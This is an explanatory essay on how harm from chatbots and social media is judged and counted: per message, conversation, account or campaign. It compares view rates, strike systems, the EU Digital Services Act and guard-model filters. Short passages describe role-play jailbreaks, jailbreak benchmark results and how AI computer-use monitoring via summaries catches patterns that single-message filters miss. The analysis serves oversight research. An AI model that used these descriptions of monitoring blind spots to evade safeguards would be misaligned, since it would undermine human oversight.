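# Choosing the unit of analysis for harm: message, conversation, user or campaign

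## What is read, judged, acted on and counted

The unit of analysis for harm from AI systems is what is judged or counted in a rate. It may be a single message, a conversation, a user, or a campaign run jointly by several people or accounts. Chatbot companies need a unit before they can enforce their rules, and researchers need one before they can say how often a model misbehaves. Choosing one is difficult because some harms take many more messages than others. A threat fits in one sentence, but a romance fraud may take two hundred friendly messages, and a moderator who read any one of them alone would probably let it pass.

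### The units

A message is one piece of text that one side sends, such as a user's question about how long to boil an egg. The user's message and the model's reply form an exchange. A conversation is everything in one chat thread. Many models now also work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, and then the visible conversation leaves out most of what happened. The trace is the full record, including tool calls and their results. If an agent books a train ticket, the conversation may hold only the request and a confirmation, while the trace also holds every timetable search, the fares returned and the payment.

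An account is a login that the provider can recognise, and the user is the person who types. Accounts and users do not always match one to one, because a couple may share a login and a translator may keep separate logins for work and home. A campaign is a set of actions by one actor (a person or an organised group) towards one goal, possibly across many accounts and services. It need not involve wrongdoing. Five neighbours who use three chatbots to draft leaflets, letters to the council and a petition against a car park are running a campaign, and no single provider could see all of it.

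### Who gives the verdict

Large chatbots usually rely on software to judge whether a text is harmful. A safety classifier (also called a filter or guard model) takes in a text and labels it allowed or harmful, often with a category such as hate speech or violence. *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) describes the task similarly and separates harmful prompts from harmful responses. This separation affects counts. When a user asks for a bomb recipe and the model refuses, the exchange adds one to the count of harmful requests and nothing to the count of harmful outputs.

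A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "safeguard" for any protective measure against an AI system causing harm. In role-play, a familiar kind of jailbreak, the user asks the model to answer as a character who has no rules. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 harmful requests to eight models, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks, and the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Their test covers only attacks that fit in one prompt, not those that continue over several messages. Many other studies report an attack success rate, the share of tested harmful goals that they count as achieved.

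Researchers use "judge" to mean whatever decides whether a reply counts as harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that a judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or another language model. Every kind makes mistakes. A false positive is a harmless item that the judge or classifier flags. For example, a filter might label a nurse's question about the highest safe dose of a painkiller as self-harm.

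The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that are flagged, can be very different from the share of flags that are wrong. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) looked for abuse aimed at the model in 1.5 million user messages, mostly from a public site where people try out and compare chatbots. Their list of phrases for identity-based hatred flagged about 0.01% of messages, so its false positive rate was tiny. But when they had a language model check 76 of those flags, it confirmed only one.

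Errors of this kind can also make equal systems look unequal. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two systems each give harmful replies half of the time, and the judge is right in 80% of cases on both. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful replies on one system and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, the measured rate of harm is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30%, or 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the other, the measured rate is 46%. Maple and colleagues found that language models acting as judges lean towards calling safe replies unsafe, which would push measured rates up.

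### Four separate choices

A moderation system or study involves four choices of unit: what the judge reads, what gets the label, what the provider blocks or bans, and what the reported rate uses as its denominator. These units can differ. For example, a provider might have its classifier read a whole conversation and label the latest reply, but ban the account and publish the share of messages that broke the rules.

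Judges often read more than they label because short replies mean little on their own. "About four hours" may answer a question about slow-cooked lamb or one about how long a poison takes to work. In the benchmark of Maple and colleagues, the judge therefore reads the prompt as context but scores only the response. Where a jailbreak has disguised the request, the judge gets the plain original. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a study of how chatbots respond to simulated people in crisis, deliberately limited what its classifier read. The tested models had the full conversation history, but the classifier received one exchange at a time, with a description of the person's situation, because earlier replies might have influenced its score for the current one. This makes the scores cleaner measurements of single replies, but ten replies that are each a little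 too agreeable could all get passable scores and still do damage together.

What gets the label varies just as much. *AICompanionBench* (2026), which concerns companion chatbots, has the judge label a whole stretch of conversation "Safe" or "Unsafe". In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), the judge rates from 1 to 7 how likely a piece of advice is to harm the particular person who receives it. Advising someone with no income to take on major debt is an example of a 7. The same advice to a well-paid surgeon would presumably score lower, so the rating depends on the recipient as well as the text. "User-level" can therefore refer to the user as a possible victim, as it does here, or as a suspect, as it does in most enforcement.

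Anthropic's monitoring of a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer shows how labels lead to action. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The click could be a test of the site or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake traffic, and a label on that one request can't distinguish the two. So a model first summarizes each exchange, then processes hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the pattern. Staff check suspicious reports against the original exchanges, and the company warns or bans the user. The published evidence is stronger for the summaries than for the reports. Human raters found 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm from. The reports are the purpose of the method,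 but Sumers and colleagues say only that they were highly reliable in practice and give no figure.

The same verdicts can produce different rates depending on the unit counted. Zeng and colleagues ran their phrase lists alongside an existing moderation classifier that had scored each message in isolation, and at least one of the two flagged 4.96% of user messages and 6.82% of conversations. The gap is modest because these conversations average fewer than two user messages each; it could be much wider on a service with long conversations. The share of users flagged can't be calculated because the data has no user identifiers. Counting distinct texts would also give a different result, since 37.4% of the flagged messages repeat an earlier flagged message word for word.

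A mixed test set has a similar effect. In *HRGuard* (2026), a paper on manipulation in relationships, the user is an attacker in half of the test dialogues and a victim in the other half. If a model gives victims almost no harmful help, its pooled rate is about half its rate among attackers, so a model that assists 40% of attackers would have a rate of about 20% in the main results.

### A worked example

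On a hypothetical chatbot service, 1,000 accounts send 100,000 messages in 10,000 conversations. Fifty of the messages are harmful, and they appear in 30 conversations from 20 accounts. One operator runs 12 of those 20 accounts. If each of the other 988 accounts on the service belongs to a different person, the service has 989 actors. Nine of them, the operator and eight others, sent harmful messages.

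| Unit | Harmful | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 50 | 100,000 | 0.05% |
| Conversations | 30 | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| Accounts | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Actors | 9 | 989 | about 0.9% |

All four rates are correct, and the highest is forty times the lowest. The rate rises from messages to accounts because the total shrinks a hundredfold while the harmful count falls only from 50 to 20. It drops by more than half from accounts to actors because twelve harmful accounts are counted as one harmful actor while the total barely changes. So bigger units do not always give higher rates, and one rate is not enough to calculate the others. The message rate would be 0.05% whether all fifty harmful messages came from one account (an account rate of 0.1%) or from fifty different accounts (an account rate of 5%).

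The unit of action also affects the outcome. A provider that blocks the 50 messages leaves all 20 accounts open. Banning the 20 accounts instead would also cut off about 1,950 harmless messages, assuming those accounts were about as active as the rest. If the provider bans an account only after three harmful messages, and the operator sent 24 of the 50, two from each of twelve accounts, none of the twelve is banned. The provider records twelve minor offenders instead of one persistent one, and the operator carries on.

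The false positive rate also depends on the unit. If the classifier wrongly flags 30 harmless messages, each from a different innocent account, it has flagged 0.03% of harmless messages. But a rule that bans accounts on the first flag would then ban 30 of the 980 innocent accounts, or about 3%.

### From one level to another

Social scientists call drawing conclusions about individuals from figures that describe groups the ecological fallacy. Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, compared foreign birth with illiteracy in the 1930 United States census. About 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born, a correlation of +0.118 among individuals. Across states, however, the correlation was −0.526 (−0.46 in a 2011 recalculation). States with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy because immigrants had tended to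 settle where the native population read better. Anyone who had only the state percentages might have concluded that immigrants were the more literate group. The state percentages don't show who within each state was illiterate, much as the message rate in the worked example doesn't show how many accounts were involved.

Zeng and colleagues found the same reversal in chat data. Within conversations, the odds of a hostile user message were about 1.6 times as high after the model had apologised. Across 24 models, however, those that apologised more received less hostility after their replies (a correlation of −0.47). A company might therefore conclude that apologies calm users if it compared models, but that they provoke users if it looked within conversations. Neither comparison establishes a cause, because models that apologise often may attract calmer users, and hostile users tend to stay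 hostile whatever the model replies.

Sometimes a larger unit gives a truer picture than a smaller one. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes how decades of warnings after Robinson left many epidemiologists with the mistaken belief that associations among individuals are intrinsically truer than associations among groups. In Sumers and colleagues' click farm example from AI monitoring, a reviewer could inspect every click, correctly find each one unremarkable, and miss the fraud.

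## Social media rules: posts, views, repeat offenders and networks

Social media companies faced the click farm problem long before chatbot companies did. Their early rules judged posts one at a time. Over roughly fifteen years they added measures that count views, penalties that follow an account, and investigations of whole networks. They kept the older rules because looking at only one of these units can miss harm that looking at another would catch.

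### Single posts

When a platform removes a post, the post itself is the unit of analysis at almost every step. A moderator or a classifier reads it, labels it and takes it down. Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, describes two routes to that decision. Software screens uploads before anyone sees them, often by comparing a file's hash (a digital fingerprint) with the hashes of material the platform has already banned. After publication, users flag posts and human moderators decide whether each one stays.

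Judging posts individually gives the person affected a specific post and a specific rule to dispute. The mistakes often come from missing context. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022) lists several. One platform blocked volunteer mask-makers while enforcing a ban on mask adverts, and another removed a picture of Captain America punching a Nazi because it depicted a Nazi.

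Judging each item separately also helps people who can produce new items quickly. In 2019 a gunman used Facebook to live-stream his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Klonick recounts that the company removed the original video fairly quickly and banned its hash, but for days other users uploaded copies altered enough to avoid a match. Facebook's teams eventually devised new hashing methods and software that also analysed behaviour.

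### Views

The number of posts a platform removes poorly measures how much harm its users see. It rises when moderators improve, but also when more people post forbidden things. A post that nobody opened counts as much as one that two million people watched.

YouTube publishes a violative view rate, an estimate of the share of video views in a quarter that went to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company samples views, sends the videos behind them to reviewers, and calculates the share from their verdicts. Because it samples views, a video with a million views is a thousand times as likely to be sampled as one with a thousand. When YouTube (2021) first released the figure, the rate was 0.16–0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000, down more than 70% from the same quarter of 2017.

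Meta's equivalent is prevalence, the estimated views of violating content divided by the estimated views of all content on Facebook or Instagram. Meta also works from a sample that reviewers label. For some kinds of violation, it samples more heavily where it expects to find them, since rare ones would otherwise hardly appear. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% over the same period, which Meta attributes to world events.

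An example shows how far removals and views can diverge. A hypothetical platform has 10 million posts and 500 million views each quarter.

| Quarter | Posts removed | Average views before removal | Harmful posts missed | Views of missed posts | All harmful views | Share of views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 200,000 | 700,000 | 0.14% |
| Second | 3,000 | 50 | 200 | 200,000 | 350,000 | 0.07% |

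Removals have tripled and views of harmful posts have halved, because the platform now catches posts much earlier. A count of posts would make the second quarter look worse, since harmful posts rose from 1,200 to 3,200, or from 0.012% to 0.032% of all posts. A minister who saw only that count might demand tougher rules, even though users had seen half as much harmful material. But if moderators had missed one more video in the second quarter and it had drawn 700,000 views, the harmful share of views would have been 0.21%, with the same number of removals.

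Engadget reports in *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* that Meta took down less content on Facebook in 2025 after loosening its moderation policies, while violent content, bullying and harassment became more prevalent. The looser rules also make these figures harder to compare with earlier ones, because a post that Meta now permits no longer counts as a violation, even if just as many people see it.

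View rates depend on the rules and the reviewers as well as on what people watch. YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 because the company had tightened its policy on online gambling, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. When several of Meta's prevalence figures rose later that year, the company said this was largely due to changes in reviewers' training and workflow, in a passage quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help to measure prevalence in the next reports, so comparisons with earlier figures will need care.

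A view rate also doesn't show how many people were exposed. At 0.17%, someone who watches 600 videos a month would see about one violating video if such videos were spread evenly over the audience. They probably aren't, because recommendation systems give people more of what they already watch. A small group may therefore see most of them. A threat that only its target reads barely changes the rate, because it adds a single view.

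The rate of wrongful removals also depends on the denominator. In figures reported by The Post Millennial, around one in ten of Meta's removals were mistakes, which amounted to fewer than one in a thousand published posts. The smaller figure is more relevant to a user about to post, and the larger to one whose post has just been removed.

### Repeat offenders

Removing a post does little to stop the person from publishing another, so platforms also count violations by account. On YouTube, a first violation usually brings a warning and later ones bring strikes, which expire after 90 days. YouTube terminates a channel that receives three strikes within 90 days. Moderators still judge single posts, but the heaviest penalty applies to the whole account and removes its harmless videos too. Meta explains in its submission under the EU's disinformation code that it may similarly restrict advertising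 by those who repeatedly post information that fact-checkers rate false or altered.

The statistics also have to reflect the change of unit. Google says that since the April–June 2025 reporting period, YouTube has counted each terminated channel once, however many violations it had. If the same channel were counted several times, the total would be hard to interpret as a number of offenders.

A fixed strike limit makes prolific accounts more likely to be banned by mistake. If a platform wrongly penalised one harmless post in 2,000, an account that posted 6,000 times in 90 days would collect three undeserved strikes on average, enough to ban it under a three-strike rule. An account that posted 20 times would almost never collect one. Strikes also do little to stop someone who spreads violations across many accounts, like the operator in the earlier worked example.

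### Networks

Facebook, now Meta, popularised the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in 2018 to describe groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. The company later narrowed the definition to coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, in which fake accounts are central.

A developer's press office might run forty accounts that pose as local parents and praise a planned shopping centre. As with the click farm, no single post breaks a rule. "The new plans look good to me" may even be the press officer's real opinion. But the press office is deceiving readers about who is speaking and how many people agree, and the evidence for that is in the links between the accounts. Coordination alone is not an offence. The five neighbours who campaigned against a car park also coordinated, but they did not invent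 other residents to make their group look larger.

Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety staff, explains why moderators came to rely on behaviour. To get round filters, people misspelled slurs, put text inside images and changed their code words weekly. A misinformation classifier could do better by mostly ignoring the words and tracking how fast and in what pattern accounts reshared a post. Regulators have taken up the idea. In the EU's disinformation code (disinfocode.eu, 2026), companies undertake to adopt clear policies against manipulative behaviours, with reference to the techniques malicious actors use.

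The disinformation researcher Camille François set out a vocabulary for these choices in a 2019 paper, *Actors, Behaviors, Content: A Disinformation ABC*. A false post announcing that a polling station has closed can break a rule about content no matter who wrote it. If five hundred automated accounts repeat it, a rule about behaviour applies, even if the announcement is true. If a foreign intelligence service runs the accounts under false names, the platform can remove them because of the actor behind them. François observed that public debate in the United States had focused on actors, technology companies on behaviour, and governments on content. Each category needs different evidence. One post may be enough to judge content, but judging behaviour requires records from many accounts, and identifying an actor often requires information from outside the platform.

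The number of channels removed in network takedowns doesn't measure the number of influence operations behind them. YouTube removed about 23,000 channels linked to coordinated influence operations in the first quarter of 2025 and just under 11,000 in the second, according to Fox Business' *YouTube has taken down approximately 34k channels marked as foreign propaganda campaigns* (2025). The number of operations could still have risen. For example, the first total could come from nine networks, one with 15,000 channels and eight with 1,000 each, and the second from eleven networks of about 1,000 each.

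### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, combines several of these units. Its duties also depend on the kind of service, according to the text from the Council of the EU.

Article 17 covers individual decisions by hosting services, which store information at their users' request. When a service hides or removes a post, stops payments, or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms, it must give the affected user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation, and the ways to appeal. Services do not have to give this statement to senders of deceptive bulk advertising.

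Article 23 covers repeat offenders on online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' content to the public. Most small firms are exempt. After a warning, platforms must suspend for a reasonable period users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content". When deciding whether to suspend someone, they must consider the number of illegal items within a given time, their proportion of everything the user posted, their gravity and, where possible, the user's intention. A plain strike count would treat an account with ten illegal items among twenty posts (50%) the same as one with ten among 20,000 (0.05%). The article also refers to the "recipient of the service", a person or organisation, rather than the account, so a platform that can link twelve accounts to one operator should arguably add their posts together.

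Under Articles 34 and 35, the service is assessed as a whole. These articles apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. At least once a year, these services must assess how their design and use contribute to systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, minors or mental well-being. They must then reduce those risks, for example by changing their recommendation algorithms or moderation. The assessment must cover manipulation through "inauthentic use", so a network of fake accounts matters even if none of its posts is illegal.

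On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave it until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). As of early December, Articles 34 and 35 therefore do not yet bind it. It is also unsettled how much of the product they will cover. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the designation was based on 159.1 million EU users of the search function, while an ordinary chat need not search the web. They think chat may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

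It is even less certain whether Articles 17 and 23 apply to chatbot users. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts, and that storage is part of what users ask for when they return to old conversations. Their argument responds to a 2023 objection by Hacker and colleagues that the model, not the user, produces the text. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, OpenAI must give a statement of reasons to a user whose account it suspends over prompts that broke its terms. Article 23 also requires that the content reach the public. In their view, custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up and can share, mostly meet that test, but private prompts don't. The rule on repeat offenders would therefore not cover someone who asked for illegal material every day in private chats, though OpenAI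 could still ban the account under its own terms.

A chatbot may also come under the law because it is part of a social network. The Commission indicated in October 2025 that large AI models could be covered when they form part of a service it had already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. X, which includes the chatbot Grok, is such a service, and the European Commission's (2026) list of enforcement actions records an investigation of Grok and X's recommendation systems from 26 January 2026.

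### Reasons for individuals, or oversight of the system

The DSA gives users rights over single decisions and also supervises whole services. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks regulators have put far too much weight on single decisions. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, described platforms moving away from an approach she calls "posts-as-trumps" and towards balancing interests across the system. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that the most important decisions come before any individual case, when a company designs its product, sets the threshold of a classifier or decides how many moderators to hire for a language. In her account, lawmakers tend to picture moderation as a court that hears one post after another, so they respond to bad moderation by adding notices and appeals. Appeals can miss a broken classifier or a harm that appears only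 in aggregate, so Douek would have platforms file annual moderation plans and compliance reports, check the quality of their decisions and submit to audits.

Klonick replies that scholars had described moderation as a system for years, and that individual decisions are part of that system. A regulator who discards them loses some of the evidence about how the system works, and users lose procedural protections that took a long time to win. She also considers it dangerous to let a government agency enforce an undefined standard of "quality" over speech. But she concedes that individual rulings are imperfect signals to the system, and that at scale they often give users too little relief, too late.

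A rough calculation supports Douek on oversight. At the 91% precision that Meta reports for Facebook, every million enforcement actions would include about 90,000 mistakes. If one wronged user in fifty appealed and won, the company would correct 1,800 mistakes and leave 88,200 in place. A regulator could learn almost nothing about the uncorrected mistakes from the appeals, because people who appeal are not a random sample. A random check of 1,000 actions would find about 90 mistakes and give a fair estimate of the error rate, but it would restore almost nobody's post. A person who has lost an account wants to know why, and has a claim to an explanation whether or not it improves the system.

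Single cases can also change the system. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on disputed content decisions, advised the company to send more specific notices when it removes content after government reports. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* puts the resulting rise in notification rates over one year at 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. This is Meta's own account, but the change it describes reached far more people than could have their cases heard by the Board. The DSA also connects individual decisions to oversight of the whole system. Article 24 requires platforms to send their statements of reasons to a public database, where researchers can count the notices written for individual users.

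### One person and one chatbot

Many of these signals exist only because posts have an audience. Lorente and Gardhouse note that ChatGPT has no native reposting or follower system, and Forum AI observes that a conversation between one user and one AI has no resharing speed to measure and no coordination to detect. View counts also stop being useful. A chatbot's reply normally has one reader, so the share of harmful views equals the share of harmful replies. If the user copies a reply into a public forum and 700,000 people read it, the chatbot provider may never find out.

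Private chats also lack bystanders. Social media platforms learn of many bad posts from users who come across them and report them, but the only witness to a private chat may be a user who wanted the harmful reply or who doesn't recognise that the conversation is harming them.

The provider can still use an account's history to ban people, and it can compare accounts, as AI companies do for their reports on influence operations. Both require looking beyond the current conversation. A filter that reads only the latest message can judge only the wording of that message.

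## Filters that score a single message or reply

Many chatbot filters score one prompt or one reply at a time. They differ in how much of the surrounding conversation they use and in whether they finish scoring before the user sees the reply.

### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free service that developers can call from their own software. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the developer sends a text, an image or both, and the endpoint returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment, instructions for self-harm and graphic violence. A score expresses the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, so 0.9 for violence does not mean worse violence than 0.6. The endpoint also returns a yes-or-no verdict for each category and an overall verdict, "flagged". The model checks only text for some categories, including hate,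 so a hateful cartoon sent without accompanying text scores 0 for hate.

The developer then has to turn the scores into a decision. The guide's example is a frame from a war film, which scores above 0.8 for violence. A film-review site might publish the frame because it hides only images that score above 0.95, while a homework app for children might block everything above 0.3. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocks. It suggests filtering content, sending it to human reviewers, or intervening with accounts that submit flagged material, so the score for a single message can lead a developer to act on an account. OpenAI also upgrades the underlying model from time to time, so a fixed threshold can start to flag more or fewer messages even if what users write stays the same.

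A newer option returns scores in the same request that generates a reply, with one result for the input and another for the output. The model still writes its reply, and the user can see it unless the developer's software checks the scores first and withholds it. If the software displays the reply as the model writes it, this check comes too late, because the scores arrive only once the reply is complete. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content, so a developer who counted every flagged output as harmful would include some refusals.

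### Guard models

Meta's Llama Guard, a language model built for moderation, classifies user prompts and model replies within a chat format that can hold several turns (*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, 2026). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The first reads a written safety policy and the dialogue so far, then labels only the latest prompt or reply as safe, unsafe or controversial. Developers can treat controversial items as safe or unsafe. When labelling a reply, the model also marks whether the reply is a refusal, which helps with the counting problem above.

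Guard models can differ greatly in how well they use a longer text. *Stateful Guardrails* reports that, on conversations written by people, the smallest Qwen3Guard ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one 99.7% of the time, while a small version of Llama Guard 3 did so about 70% of the time (chance is 50%).

### Streaming filters

If a guard model needs the finished reply, the developer must either make the user wait or show the text and withdraw it later if it proves harmful. Streaming filters judge the reply as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The second version of Qwen3Guard labels the prompt first and then every token of the reply. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that reads the prompt and the reply so far, scores the newest token, and stops the reply once it has counted a preset number of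 harmful tokens.

Even rare errors add up when a filter scores every token. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming filters, counts a reply as unsafe if the filter triggers at any point. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000 and its errors are independent, it has about a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless 500-token reply (1 − 0.9999^500). Qwen3Guard therefore flags a reply only after two suspicious tokens in a row. This rule would almost eliminate false alarms if errors were independent, but errors probably cluster. For example, a harmless sentence about rat poison could mislead a filter for several tokens in a row.

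The filter also has to catch the harm early enough. Qwen's researchers asked people to mark the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 replies, and the filter's first flag fell in that sentence in about 86% of cases. Detection was slower when the text included the model's reasoning before its answer, with the filter catching the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

In Li and colleagues' training data, the rate of harm depends on the unit counted. About 44% of the 29,000 replies are harmful, but only about 29% of the sentences and 20% of the words are. The figure for words depends partly on the researchers' decision to label nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful and leave out words such as "of".

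| Filter | What it reads | What it labels | When the verdict comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint | A text or image, or the input and output of one request | Each input or output | After the full text |
| Llama Guard | A prompt or reply in a chat | The prompt or reply | After the full text |
| Qwen3Guard, standard | The latest prompt or reply, with earlier dialogue | The latest prompt or reply | After the full text |
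| Qwen3Guard, streaming | The prompt, then the reply so far | The prompt, then each token | While the model writes |
| Li and colleagues' monitor | The prompt and the reply so far | Each token | While the model writes |

### How researchers test filters

Researchers usually test a filter on single labeled prompts and replies, and report an F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the filter flags. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a filter scores well only if both are high. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and a filter flags 120 messages, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 67%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 0.73.

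F1 also depends on the base rate, which is how common harmful items are among everything examined. The filter in this example wrongly flags 40 of 900 harmless messages, or 4.4%. If its recall and false positive rate stay the same, its F1 changes with the mix of messages:

| Share of messages that are harmful | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 80% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 67% | 80% | 0.73 |
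| 0.1% | 1.8% | 80% | 0.03 |

A test set in which half the examples are harmful can make a filter look excellent even if nearly all the filter's flags on a real service would be wrong.

On English test sets in the Qwen3Guard report, Llama Guard 3 averages 79.4 out of 100 for prompts and 70.7 for replies. The newer Llama Guard 4 scores slightly lower, at 75.9 and 67.5. The largest Qwen3Guard averages 90.0 and 83.9, but these averages use whichever treatment of controversial items scored better on each test set. A developer has to choose one setting without knowing the right answers. Counting controversial items as unsafe gives 91.4 on the Aegis test set and 68.8 on OpenAI's, while counting them as safe gives 76.0 and 81.3.

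Qwen's researchers found that test sets disagree more about which prompts are harmful than about which replies are. They suspect that some test-set creators label borderline prompts harmless because a model may answer them safely, while others want to stop any risky prompt before it reaches the model. The same question can then be labeled harmless in one test set and harmful in another.

Scores from different papers can be hard to compare even when the test sets share a name. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 87.4 for Llama Guard 3 on replies from Safe-RLHF, while the Qwen3Guard report gives 45.2. The two papers cite different publications for the data, so they may have used different versions.

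Streaming seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Qwen's streaming filter scores about two points lower on average than the standard version. Li and colleagues report an F1 above 0.95, averaged over harmful and harmless replies, after their monitor has read an average of only the first 18% of a reply. But the prompt probably helps the monitor a good deal. In their full dataset, a filter that ignored the reply and called it harmful whenever the prompt was harmful would be right about 79% of the time.

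Test sets also leave out much of what moderators need. Machlovi and colleagues found that labels often don't grade severity or record the user's intent, and that few sets pair harmful prompts with the replies they produced. On their combined benchmark, OpenAI's endpoint scored 0.64 for prompts and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.61, and both scored below 0.60 for replies.

### Flagging too much and too little

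F1 does not show whether a filter tends to miss harmful items or flag harmless ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested moderators on about 1,400 items from seven existing test sets, and roughly half of the items were harmful. The items include prompts, prompt–reply pairs, dialogues and statements about social groups, so even the average error rate combines results for several units of analysis. All the items are in English, none tests a filter over successive turns, and each has only a yes-or-no label.

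Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo 2 7B, a model of similar size, flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was more balanced, flagging 10% of the harmless items and missing 19% of the harmful ones. Dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the items it missed involved harms the policy doesn't cover.

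Hu also estimated which model would have the lowest expected loss per item. This is the share of harmless items times the false-alarm rate, plus the share of harmful items times the miss rate times how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If 1% of items are harmful and both mistakes are equally bad, OLMo's expected loss is 0.99 × 0.098 + 0.01 × 0.541, or about 0.10. The figure for Gemma 2 9B, which has the best F1 among the five ranked models, is about 0.27. But a filter that flagged nothing would have an expected loss of only 0.01. OLMo beats having no filter only if a miss is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm. Several of the test sets contain deliberately difficult harmless items, so false-alarm rates on ordinary traffic would probably be lower. Even so, a filter that checks every message needs a very low false-alarm rate to be worth using.

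### How earlier messages change a label

*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a comment, "Keep the hell out", that looks hostile on its own. The previous comment asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie", so the reply is a helpful answer. A moderator who saw only the reply would probably have removed it.

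Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, measured how often context changes a comment's label. Two groups rated the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions, and only one group saw the previous comment and the discussion title. The majority label differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. With context, nine of these changed to toxic and four changed to non-toxic.

Only 5% of the labels changed with context, but few of the comments were toxic. Raters who saw the context called 16 comments toxic, and raters who didn't had labeled nine of those non-toxic. These numbers are too small for a precise estimate, but they show how a low error rate among all comments can hide a high one among the toxic comments.

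Later studies often found the opposite. Xenos and colleagues showed raters 10,000 news comments, each with the comment before it, and compared the results with earlier ratings made without context. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. Different people gave the two sets of ratings, so some of these shifts are due to chance. The yes-or-no label changed for only 5.3% of comments. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Menini and colleagues in which raters called 18% of 8,000 tweets abusive when they saw each tweet alone, but 10% when they saw all the preceding messages in the thread.

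Whether context makes a post seem more or less toxic may also depend on the subject. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) added AI-written comments before and after posts about eight social groups. The comments tended to make posts about Muslims, women and Black people seem more toxic, and posts about the other groups less toxic. Existing moderation tools averaged 63.6% accuracy on the whole dataset and 59.6% on the posts with added context. Because the researchers deliberately included both harmful and harmless contexts, their results don't show how often context matters in real discussions.

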